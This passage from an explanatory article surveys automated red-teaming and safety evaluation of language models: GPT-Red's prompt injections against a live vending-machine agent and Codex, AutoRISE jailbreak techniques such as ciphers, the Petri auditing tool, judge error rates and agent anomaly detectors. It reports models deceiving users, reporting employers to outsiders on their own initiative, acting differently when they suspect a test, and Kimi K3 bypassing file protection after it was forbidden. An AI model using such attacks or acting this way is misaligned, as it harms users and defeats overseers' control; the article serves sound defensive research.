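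The researchers add that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red receives a scenario, a location and a goal, and searches for words that achieve the goal. Someone else has to notice, for example, that a calendar invitation can carry instructions. A high success rate on a list of scenarios therefore doesn't show that the list is complete.

The second test was on a live system, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine.

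The simulation closely mirrored the live agent, and an outsider might not be able to build such a close copy. Even so, GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software, and the attack worked outside a test environment. Results from a single machine aren't enough to estimate how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

GPT-Red succeeded by using fabricated data to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Training the model to resist such messages would help, but the application should also verify who sent them, as NVISO's example of the missing permission check suggests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and reported in July that new safeguards were being tested.

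In the third test, GPT-Red had to make Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, leak data in ten scenarios. Codex ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could choose the order of the scenarios and apply what it learned in one to the next. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each with the same software. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The sample is small, but because both models used the same software, this comparison isolates the effect of GPT-Red's training better than the comparison with humans does.

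### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, which has three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model of four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The sixfold improvement is hard to interpret without the failure rates behind it. A fall from 60% to 10% would leave a serious problem, while a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% would concern a model that was already robust. The earlier model was also not an untrained baseline, since OpenAI had been using precursors of GPT-Red for several releases. (The preprint dates this practice to GPT-5.2 and the launch post to GPT-5.3.)

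An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates the defending model's written reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as a conclusion it has already reached. In OpenAI's benchmark, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Researchers outside OpenAI found the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests that it is not a quirk of OpenAI's tests.

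The results for indirect injection are worse. OpenAI added them to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on 3 August. TechRepublic reported that attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate. For an agent that reads email and web pages, the indirect rate matters more, because anyone who can email the user can try such an attack.

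### Attacks that GPT-5.6 had not seen

All these figures come from OpenAI, and the 0.05% figure measures resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training data. A model could learn to recognise GPT-Red's attacks very well and still be vulnerable to someone who writes differently.

OpenAI's researchers anticipated this problem and kept several kinds of indirect attack out of GPT-5.6's training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and withheld the area of programming agents entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test.

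The researchers rightly regard this as good generalisation, since GPT-5.6 had trained on none of these attacks. But in each test at least 11% of the attacks succeeded, and in the worst almost half did. These rates don't estimate failures in everyday use, because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked on other models. Some of the apparent failures may also be labelling errors or ambiguous cases. Still, the results show that GPT-5.6's resistance drops considerably when an attack is stronger than those it trained on or comes in an unfamiliar setting.

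GPT-5.6 was also tested against the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, and it resisted all of them. The software recorded one success, but a person checked it and found a grading error. This is useful evidence because the attacks came from people rather than GPT-Red. However, they were written for earlier models, and the people who wrote them had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6.

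Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks that OpenAI's own attackers generated. The sixth, TensorTrust, comes from an online game in which players try to get past each other's password protection. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six.

OpenAI also claims that the training did not reduce usefulness. Its launch post reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested for *over-refusal*, the rejection of legitimate requests, but it gives no figures for either. In defending against prompt injection, over-refusal can take the form of ignoring instructions that the user wants followed. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions in a file. The agent should follow those instructions but ignore a line in the same file that asks for the user's passwords. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a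 file would do very well on injection benchmarks but fail to install the program. Figures on such cases would make OpenAI's claim much easier to assess.

### GPT-6 Astra and a test from outside

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for the company's next flagship model, which was released in September and again trained against an automated attacker. The card also includes a test by Gray Swan, which develops red-teaming tools and runs public competitions. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions in 2026 and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario.

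| Successful attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct injections, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra is more robust on every measure, and the outside test confirms that the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's own attacks. The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's indirect test, but by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's figures count 15 attempts together, which makes the difference between the models look slightly smaller. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the figures would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only a factor of 3.5.

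The absolute rates support the same conclusion. If OpenAI's attacks on Astra succeed in 0.21% of independent attempts on average, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in at most 3% of scenarios. Gray Swan's rate for Astra was 8.5%. For Sol, the same calculation gives a maximum of 44%, but Gray Swan's rate was only 27.0%. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore harder than OpenAI's for Astra to resist, but not harder in general. We would expect this if training had made Astra especially resistant to the kind of attacker it trained against. The two tests also use different scenarios, which could explain part of the gap.

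Gray Swan's test has limits too. It used a fixed set of attacks that could not adapt to Astra, and the Astra checkpoint it tested had safeguards enabled. A determined attacker who could study Astra's responses would probably do better than 8.5%. The most informative test would be for an outside team to train its own attacker against the finished model.

### Conversations, images and forbidden content

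OpenAI's researchers say GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks that involve images, and jailbreaks aimed at content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

The image tasks use the same threat model, but the attacker has to submit a picture. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address on it. If the picture replaces one that the agent needs, it must keep the facts required for the task. The preprint includes examples of image attacks, but its main results on GPT-5.6's robustness concern text.

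Multi-turn jailbreaks remained a weak point over the summer. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI released for ChatGPT in August, describes tests in which attackers probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. Both models performed only about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI ran them at their lowest reasoning settings and treats the results as provisional because it is still changing the test.

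In the same report, Sol resisted all the known injections in a benchmark of connected services such as email. Its predecessors had already scored between 99.8% and 100%, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between the models, and OpenAI has since retired it.

OpenAI reports that by September Astra resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier models did, even though the attackers in the test had not been used to train it and differed considerably from those that had. In a separate test with fixed jailbreak prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This is a better design than testing a model only on the attacker it was trained against, although OpenAI still built both attackers.

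### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Training an attacker and defender together predates GPT-Red. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model with 8 billion parameters plays both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to make them harder to recognise as harmful, and harmless requests to make them look suspicious while staying harmless. It then answers the rewritten requests as the defender. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The rewards for the two roles are zero-sum, apart from some smaller terms.

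A theoretical argument supports the method. Suppose a reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1, with a plain refusal always scoring 0, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker could use that prompt, so the defender's score at equilibrium would be negative. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. Every answer at equilibrium must therefore score at least 0, which the researchers define as safe.

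The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may not, and "safe" only means safe according to the reward model. If that model mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the answer counts as safe under the theorem.

In the experiments, the attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, by a measure that compares the meanings of sentences. The second attacker's attacks became less diverse during training. OpenAI's researchers later saw a similar tendency towards mode collapse with far larger models.

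Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. The table shows how often several models complied with adversarial prompts from one dataset. The second and third trained models also learned from ordinary conversations.

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Complied with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Official Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 98.4% |
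| Self-play without written reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |
| Training on fixed attacks | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 24.0% | 80.6% |

Self-play with private reasoning, which the other side can't see, made the model considerably safer than training on fixed attacks did. But the model also refused 19.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.6% after training on fixed attacks and 1.6% for the official model. The variant without written reasoning had the best safety result in the first column, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's claim about over-refusal therefore needs supporting figures.

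General knowledge hardly changed, but the models got worse at following instructions. On a test of whether answers meet all the requirements in a prompt, the score fell from 73.8% for the starting model to 59.2% after self-play with private reasoning. The study also covers only single-turn attacks, mostly on one family of models.

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves computation, but the finished defender has also learned to write attacks. Liu and colleagues consider this risk minimal, partly because the model sometimes refused to play the attacker. OpenAI avoids the problem by keeping GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

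### AutoRISE: an agent that rewrites the attack program

Self-play changes a model's weights, whereas AutoRISE, by Gautam and colleagues, changes only the program that produces the attacks. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, can edit one file, which determines which techniques the program uses, how it combines them and which targets receive which attacks. Other software, which the agent can't edit, runs the program for five minutes and scores the results. The agent reads the results, hypothesizes why some attacks failed, and edits the file again. The system keeps an edit if the score rises and reverses it if not.

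The success rate makes up 60% of the score. Diversity, novelty, the range of harms and the range of targets make up 10% each. Three judge models from different companies vote on each answer, which reduces the risk that one judge's errors steer the search.

To test whether rewriting the program helps, the researchers ran 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 with three levels of freedom. In the later rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could adjust only numbers such as the weight of each technique. It was 64% when the agent could also add written descriptions of new techniques, and 79% when it could change anything in the file. With full freedom, the agent wrote code that merged several techniques and chose between them according to the type of harm. The experiment tested only GPT-4.1, so the advantage may differ on more robust models.

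The researchers then collected 200 successful prompts from a run against four moderately robust models. On five other models, these prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, 17 percentage points more than the best existing collection. Success rates ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1-mini is closely related to GPT-4.1, one of the four models used in the run. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the new prompts average 28.0% and the best existing collection 19.5%, a lead of 8.5 points.

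A second run targeted GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models with stronger safety training. The starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent then developed one technique that disguises requests in a cipher and another that puts many harmless examples before them. These two techniques account for 97% of the run's successful jailbreaks. The score rewards diversity and novelty but measures them by comparing the text of the prompts, so a few techniques can still dominate.

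The two runs together cost about $116 and took about 15 hours, whereas GPT-Red needed one of the largest training runs of its kind. A small company or a malicious attacker could afford AutoRISE. But its individual findings are less dependable than its averages. When the researchers sent the prompts from the second run again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

AutoRISE also has no defender that learns from the results of its attacks, although Gautam and colleagues describe a defence that evolves alongside the attacks as a natural extension.

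## Petri: a language model judges whether behaviour was unsafe

In GPT-Red and AutoRISE, an automatic score determines which attacks survive, so a faulty score misdirects the whole search. Petri, an open-source testing tool, is a good case for studying such scores because a judge model produces all of its scores. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic scenarios in January 2026. Version 3.0 came out in May 2026. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then transferred its development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit.

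Some of Petri's tests ask the target for help with a crime, much as a jailbreak does. Many others put the target in a situation where it could deceive someone or disable a safeguard, and leave the choice to the target.

### From a written scenario to a score

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the target helps a hospital to review a patient's case. A memo among the files reveals that the administrators monitor its recommendations for cost and shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The target could switch off the monitoring by editing a settings file. A test then goes as follows:

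1. A researcher describes the scenario in a few sentences of plain English, called a *seed instruction*.
2. The *auditor*, a language model, writes the target's system prompt, invents its tools and plays the hospital administrator.
3. The target answers or calls a tool. There is no hospital database, so the auditor also writes what the tool returns.
4. The auditor decides how to continue. It can send another message, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
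5. The judge reads the finished transcript, quotes the important passages, writes a summary and gives scores from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
6. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most interesting ones.

In version 3.0, researchers can adjust the auditor and the target independently.

The judge quotes before it summarises because Anthropic found that this made it invent fewer details. Judges also sometimes rated a transcript as misaligned, contrary to their instructions, apparently because it contained something else worth flagging. Adding scoring dimensions such as "disappointing behaviour" seemed to reduce this error, although the evidence is anecdotal.

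### The first study

Anthropic tested 14 target models on 111 seed instructions. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both auditor and judge. Each auditor ran every seed instruction once on each target, which produced 555 transcripts per target and 7,770 in total. All five judges scored every transcript, which produced 38,850 sets of scores.

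Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied for the best results overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, most often in extreme scenarios. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B often failed to call tools correctly, so a good score for either may partly reflect an inability to act.

Each score is an average over all 111 scenarios, most of which give the target no occasion for the behaviour being scored, so it doesn't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. If Anthropic had included twice as many scenarios about shutdown, the average score for self-preservation would probably have risen without any change in the models. The scores are more meaningful for comparing models on the same scenarios, which is how Anthropic recommends using them.

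Anthropic assessed the judges by comparing them with each other rather than with human ratings. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, its two scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The two Claude models agreed with each other more than any other pair of judges did. o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with those judges more closely on other companies' models.

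Averaging over five judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but the judges can agree and still be wrong. Only human ratings of the same transcripts could show whether GPT-5 was too lenient towards OpenAI's models or the other judges were too strict. Anthropic advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have reviewed themselves.

### Whistleblowing over clean water

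Even a correct score may need interpretation. In several scenarios, targets tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders such as the authorities. Anthropic studied this by giving the targets routine work, such as summarising documents, and hiding evidence of wrongdoing among the files. It counted only the clearest cases, those the judge scored 9 or 10.

Targets reported wrongdoing much more often when they worked autonomously towards a goal that the wrongdoing conflicted with, such as patient wellbeing. Those that worked as assistants usually told the user and left the decision to them. Targets were less likely to contact outsiders if the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Suggestive remarks in the documents, for instance that a regulator must not find out, measurably affected only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

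The most revealing scenarios contained no wrongdoing. In one, a company discharged clean water into the ocean. The documents described this as safe, but staff wrote that they wanted to keep it quiet. Some targets still tried to report the company, although less often than in scenarios with wrongdoing. Anthropic suspects that models are partly following a pattern from stories, where a secret memo usually means a scandal.

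Even when a judge correctly records that the target wrote to a regulator, someone still has to decide whether this was wrong. Anthropic accepts that such reports could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers them generally inappropriate for current models, which see little of the situation and often misunderstand it. The right fix also depends on the cause. If the target misread harmless documents, it needs to get better at assessing evidence. If it assessed them correctly but had no authority to contact outsiders, restricting its email access would be a simpler fix.

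The auditor can also influence the behaviour being judged. In some early tests, the target told the user about the problem and waited, and the auditor then asked whether any authorities should know. A target that then contacted the authorities was following a hint. The judge might give it the same score as a target that acted on its own, so a reviewer has to read the whole exchange.

### How judge errors change a success rate

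When the result is an attack success rate, judge errors have effects that we can calculate. Let *s* be the true success rate, *t* the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The measured rate *m* is then

*m* = *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*

This explains why the two systems in the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues score 46% and 60% when both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but the mix of errors differs. On the first system, it correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. Because the true rate is 50%, the score is the average of the two, 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, which average 60%.

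False positives matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If a new defence reduces the true success rate from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 13.5% to about 5.9%. The defence stops nine out of ten attacks that used to succeed but appears to stop only a little more than half, and about 85% of the remaining flags are false alarms. False negatives instead make a target look safer than it is.

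Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless answers and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attack that never works could therefore have a measured success rate of 63% if one flagged answer counts as a success.

If *t* and *f* are known, the true rate can be recovered as

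*s* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The correction gives a true rate of 50% for both systems above. But it needs separate values of *t* and *f* for every system and attack, since using the first system's values for the second would give 73%.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first is *measurement validity*, which requires accurate judges: the measured rates must be good estimates of the quantities they are supposed to represent. The second is *conceptual coherence*, which means that those quantities must themselves be comparable. In a medical trial, it would be a mistake to compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, even if the researchers counted the survivors accurately. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer is the same kind of mistake, and a perfect judge would not correct it.

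### Judges under attack

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. Its accuracy may fall in red-teaming because an attack can distort the target's language, and another target may refuse or comply in a style that the judge has not encountered. A search guided by the judge's scores also tends to select answers that the judge has scored wrongly, a risk that Wei and colleagues' system shares.

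Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024) raised this concern earlier, in *Automated Progressive Red Teaming*. They trained an attacker with the help of two reward models, which scored the safety and helpfulness of the target's answers. They reported that these models tended to become less accurate as the attacks grew more sophisticated, but gave no figures for the decline.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures the problem by comparing the verdicts of four widely used judges with human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and ran five attacks on four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. People labelled 6,642 of the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

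On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and target. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of the largest Gemma model's. Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not help much. Given a random harmful answer and a random harmless answer to the same attack on Llama, the judge JailJudge scores the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

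These near-chance figures cover only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers had people label only those. They exclude plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Suppose an attack produces 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 ambiguous answers. A judge that is right about all the refusals and 57% of the ambiguous answers has an overall accuracy of about 96%. But the ambiguous answers determine the success rate, so a judge can do very well in validation and still be nearly useless for comparing attacks.

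The selection also gives some indication of how often StrongREJECT raises false alarms. Of the answers it flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless by the paper's counts, so about 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings, which fits the counts.) The rate was this high even though an answer counted as harmful whenever the model tried to comply, including when its instructions would not have worked.

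Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries it up to 10,000 times, benefited most from the judge's false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes that the judge missed. The researchers also tracked several attacks during optimisation and found no consistent increase in how harmful people rated the answers.

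False alarms also outnumbered misses in another audit. For *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, people labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds, but "probable overestimates" would be more accurate because the judge also missed some unsafe answers. The bias also affects comparisons between defences, because one that makes a model explain its refusals would produce more false alarms than one that makes it refuse in a single sentence.

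Much less is known about how often judges miss unsafe answers to attacks, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no labels for answers that its first judge considered safe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a Chinese-language benchmark that can measure both misses and false alarms. It contains 538 harmful requests and 8,877 adversarial versions of them, made with 21 attack methods. Judges' verdicts on the answers are compared with reference labels based on a written policy.

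### An attacker that satisfies the detector

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment at NVIDIA that used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker to get malware from a target. A program counted an attack as successful if the target's answer contained code. It did not try to recognise malware, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why.

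The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes. The target often replied with some code, and the attacker received the full reward. The request was nearly harmless, and answering it revealed no weakness in the target. If a developer treated these false positives as findings and trained the target to refuse, the target would learn to turn down ordinary programming requests.

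Padmakumar and colleagues then changed the method, giving the attacker many different goals and having a judge model assess each answer with five yes-or-no questions written for that goal. They found no significant exploitation of the judge in these runs. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on new goals.

However, a judge model scored the familiar goals, while programs scored the new ones. The gap between 85% and 29% therefore reflects both the attacker's difficulty with new goals and the difference between the scorers. When the researchers read examples, they found that the program that checked for malware missed code in some programming languages. It also counted answers as successes when the target had refused the request but supplied related code.

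### What it costs to check a judge

The most direct way to check the judge is to have people review some of the transcripts. Petri's transcripts are often tens of thousands of tokens long. At ten minutes each, reading all 7,770 from the first study would take about 1,300 hours. A random sample of 400 would take about 67 hours and would estimate the judge's overall error rate to within about five percentage points.

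Reviewers need larger samples to find rare failures. If they read 300 transcripts that the judge passed as safe and find no unsafe behaviour, up to 1% of all the passed transcripts could still be unsafe (at 95% confidence). In a study of Petri's size, that could be dozens of missed failures. The judge's error rates also vary between attacks and targets, so a careful comparison needs a sample for each combination. Reviewers also need clear criteria and some training. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside annotators had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the labels they rechecked.

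Using several judges is easier to automate, but it multiplies the cost of scoring. The benefit depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three independent judges that are each 80% accurate is right 90% of the time. If each is only 57% accurate, the vote is right 60% of the time. Actual judges share mistakes, so the gain is smaller. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the errors were independent, it would have stayed close to its usual level.

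The researchers also propose a measure of agreement. If *p* is the share of judges that flag an answer, the measure is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where a term with a share of 0 counts as 0. It is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. With four judges, a three-to-one vote gives about 0.19. An owner could use this to send disputed transcripts to human reviewers first. But the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong, so reviewers should also read a random selection of the undisputed ones.

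A program can replace the judge by checking what actually happened. In the earlier example of the email assistant, a record of outgoing files would show whether the assistant had sent a confidential file. This requires a test environment with working files, accounts and network addresses, which takes engineering time to build. Petri saves that time by having the auditor write the tool results, so a transcript may describe an upload even though no file exists. A program can then verify at most that the target made the tool call.

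Outcome checks are also narrow. A program that monitors the upload tool will miss a file that the assistant pastes into an email, and no log records whether an answer deceived someone. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red shows that attackers exploit loopholes in these programs too.

A narrower question can make a judge's task easier. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used a broad judge to rate how far programming agents went beyond what the user had asked for. The three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, so they looked almost equally harmless. Separate judges looked for one specific act in each scenario, such as making a write-protected file writable, and found it in 1% to 94% of tests, depending on the model and scenario. The specific questions revealed differences that the averages had hidden, but someone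 has to know in advance which acts to look for.

### When the target suspects a test

The target may behave differently because it recognises the test, and a better judge can't fix that. If suspicion makes a model more careful, the transcript looks safer than the model's behaviour in real use would be. Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for behaviours such as self-preservation to be slight underestimates for this reason. The error can also go the other way, since a model that treats the scenario as fiction may blow the whistle because the plot seems to call for it.

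Petri's first version gave targets many clues that they were being tested. Some messages had dates from before the end of the target's training data, so the target could work out that the conversation wasn't live. The auditor also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large collection of real chats, and it asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the existing seed instructions and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic tested these changes on ten models by counting how often the models wrote that they might be in a test. On Claude models, the median reduction relative to the earlier rate was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both.

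Some clues are hard to remove because the test depends on them. For example, a scenario about abuse of authority has to give the target unusual authority. Greater realism also led several targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among more routine material. A lower score can therefore mean that the target didn't notice the opportunity to act.

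Lim and Neo start from a real session between a programmer and a coding agent instead of inventing the whole scenario. They cut the session at a suitable point and let the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. Their judge scores only what happens after the cut. They ran 900 tests, using 100 sessions, three scenarios and three models.

A language model judged realism by comparing test transcripts with real ones and choosing the more realistic. The continued sessions won 42% of the comparisons and the original sessions they came from won 43%, so the continuation barely reduced realism. Scenarios that Petri built from scratch won only 29%. The comparison covers just ten of the sessions, all about programming, but the gap between the continued sessions and Petri's scenarios is large.

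No target stated outright that it was in a test, and a target seemed unsure in only five of the 900 transcripts. In one of those five, Kimi K3 wrote that a locked file might be part of a test. The same scan flagged one of the 100 real sessions, so suspicion was no more common in the tests than in ordinary use.

Kimi K3 continued to bypass file protection after the project's instructions explicitly forbade it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. This matches what Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had already reported, that the model is excessively proactive.

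All these counts rely on what the target writes. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and training could teach it to stop saying so without making it less aware. Anthropic expects its changes to reduce unspoken awareness as well, but acknowledges it has no concrete evidence of how much.

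## Anomaly detection in the action records of AI agents

Lim and Neo's narrow questions cover only acts that someone has thought of. Anomaly detection avoids this limit by learning from normal behaviour. Agents produce many examples of normal behaviour, because every tool call can leave a record of the tool's name, input and output.

Building a detector takes four steps:

1. Record runs in which the agent behaved normally.
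2. Build a model of them, such as the average and usual spread of some measurements.
3. Score each new run by its distance from that model.
4. Choose a threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

Suppose an agent makes 8 tool calls in an average run, with a standard deviation of 2. A run with 15 calls is 3.5 standard deviations from the average, so its score is 3.5. If 1% of normal runs score above 3, a threshold of 3 gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

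Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, choose their thresholds using *trusted runs*, whose outcomes show that the agent succeeded. In their main tests, they allow the detector to flag 10% of these runs. The developer can therefore set the false positive rate without any examples of failure, but can't tell from the trusted runs how many failures the detector will catch.

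### TraceAegis: learning the normal order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns rules from tool-call records. The detector reads the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts, reasoning or weights.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up a list of accepted symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and fetches a checklist for each department. TraceAegis learns what is normal for this agent as follows:

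1. It sorts the tools into levels. The keyword lookup comes before the recommendation, which comes before the checklists, so these tools occupy three levels. Tools that can swap places without affecting the result share a level.
2. It splits each run into *execution units*. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. One unit then leads from the keywords through the recommendation to orthopaedics, and another leads from the same two calls to psychiatry.
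3. A language model writes a rule for each unit, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. The language model merges rules that have the same sequence of tools. If arm pain also led to orthopaedics, the merged rule covers both.

Splitting runs into units keeps the number of patterns manageable. The agent can choose from 18 departments, so it can visit two different ones in 306 possible sequences. A detector that stored whole runs would need an example of each sequence, while TraceAegis needs only 18 units.

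A new run has to pass two checks. The structural check tests whether each of the run's units has occurred before. A run fails this check if the agent fetches a checklist before looking up the keywords. The semantic check tests whether the content fits the rule. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the structural check but fails the semantic one.

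A language model performs the semantic check, with instructions to treat one matching item in each set of conditions as enough and to ignore unrelated extra items. This leniency avoids alarms over harmless variation, but an attacker could try to exploit it by adding a harmful item to a legitimate one.

TraceAegis gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a numerical distance. So an owner who gets too many false alarms has no threshold to raise, and would have to change the rules or the instructions for matching them.

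### Tests in a clinic, a purchasing department and a company

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. For each, they collected 1,300 normal runs and constructed 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal runs, an improper request or a malicious tool response led the agent to call tools in an order that did not appear in the normal runs. In the other half, the order was familiar but the content was wrong, such as when the agent recommended psychiatry for back pain.

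The TraceAegis paper compares language models that judge the runs directly with the same models used inside TraceAegis. The table shows the results for the two strongest models. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that each test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, so the number of false alarms can be calculated.

| Detector | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
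|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 233 | 6 | 147 | 7 |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 291 | 23 | 280 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 233 | 15 | 227 | 12 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 | 280 | 21 |

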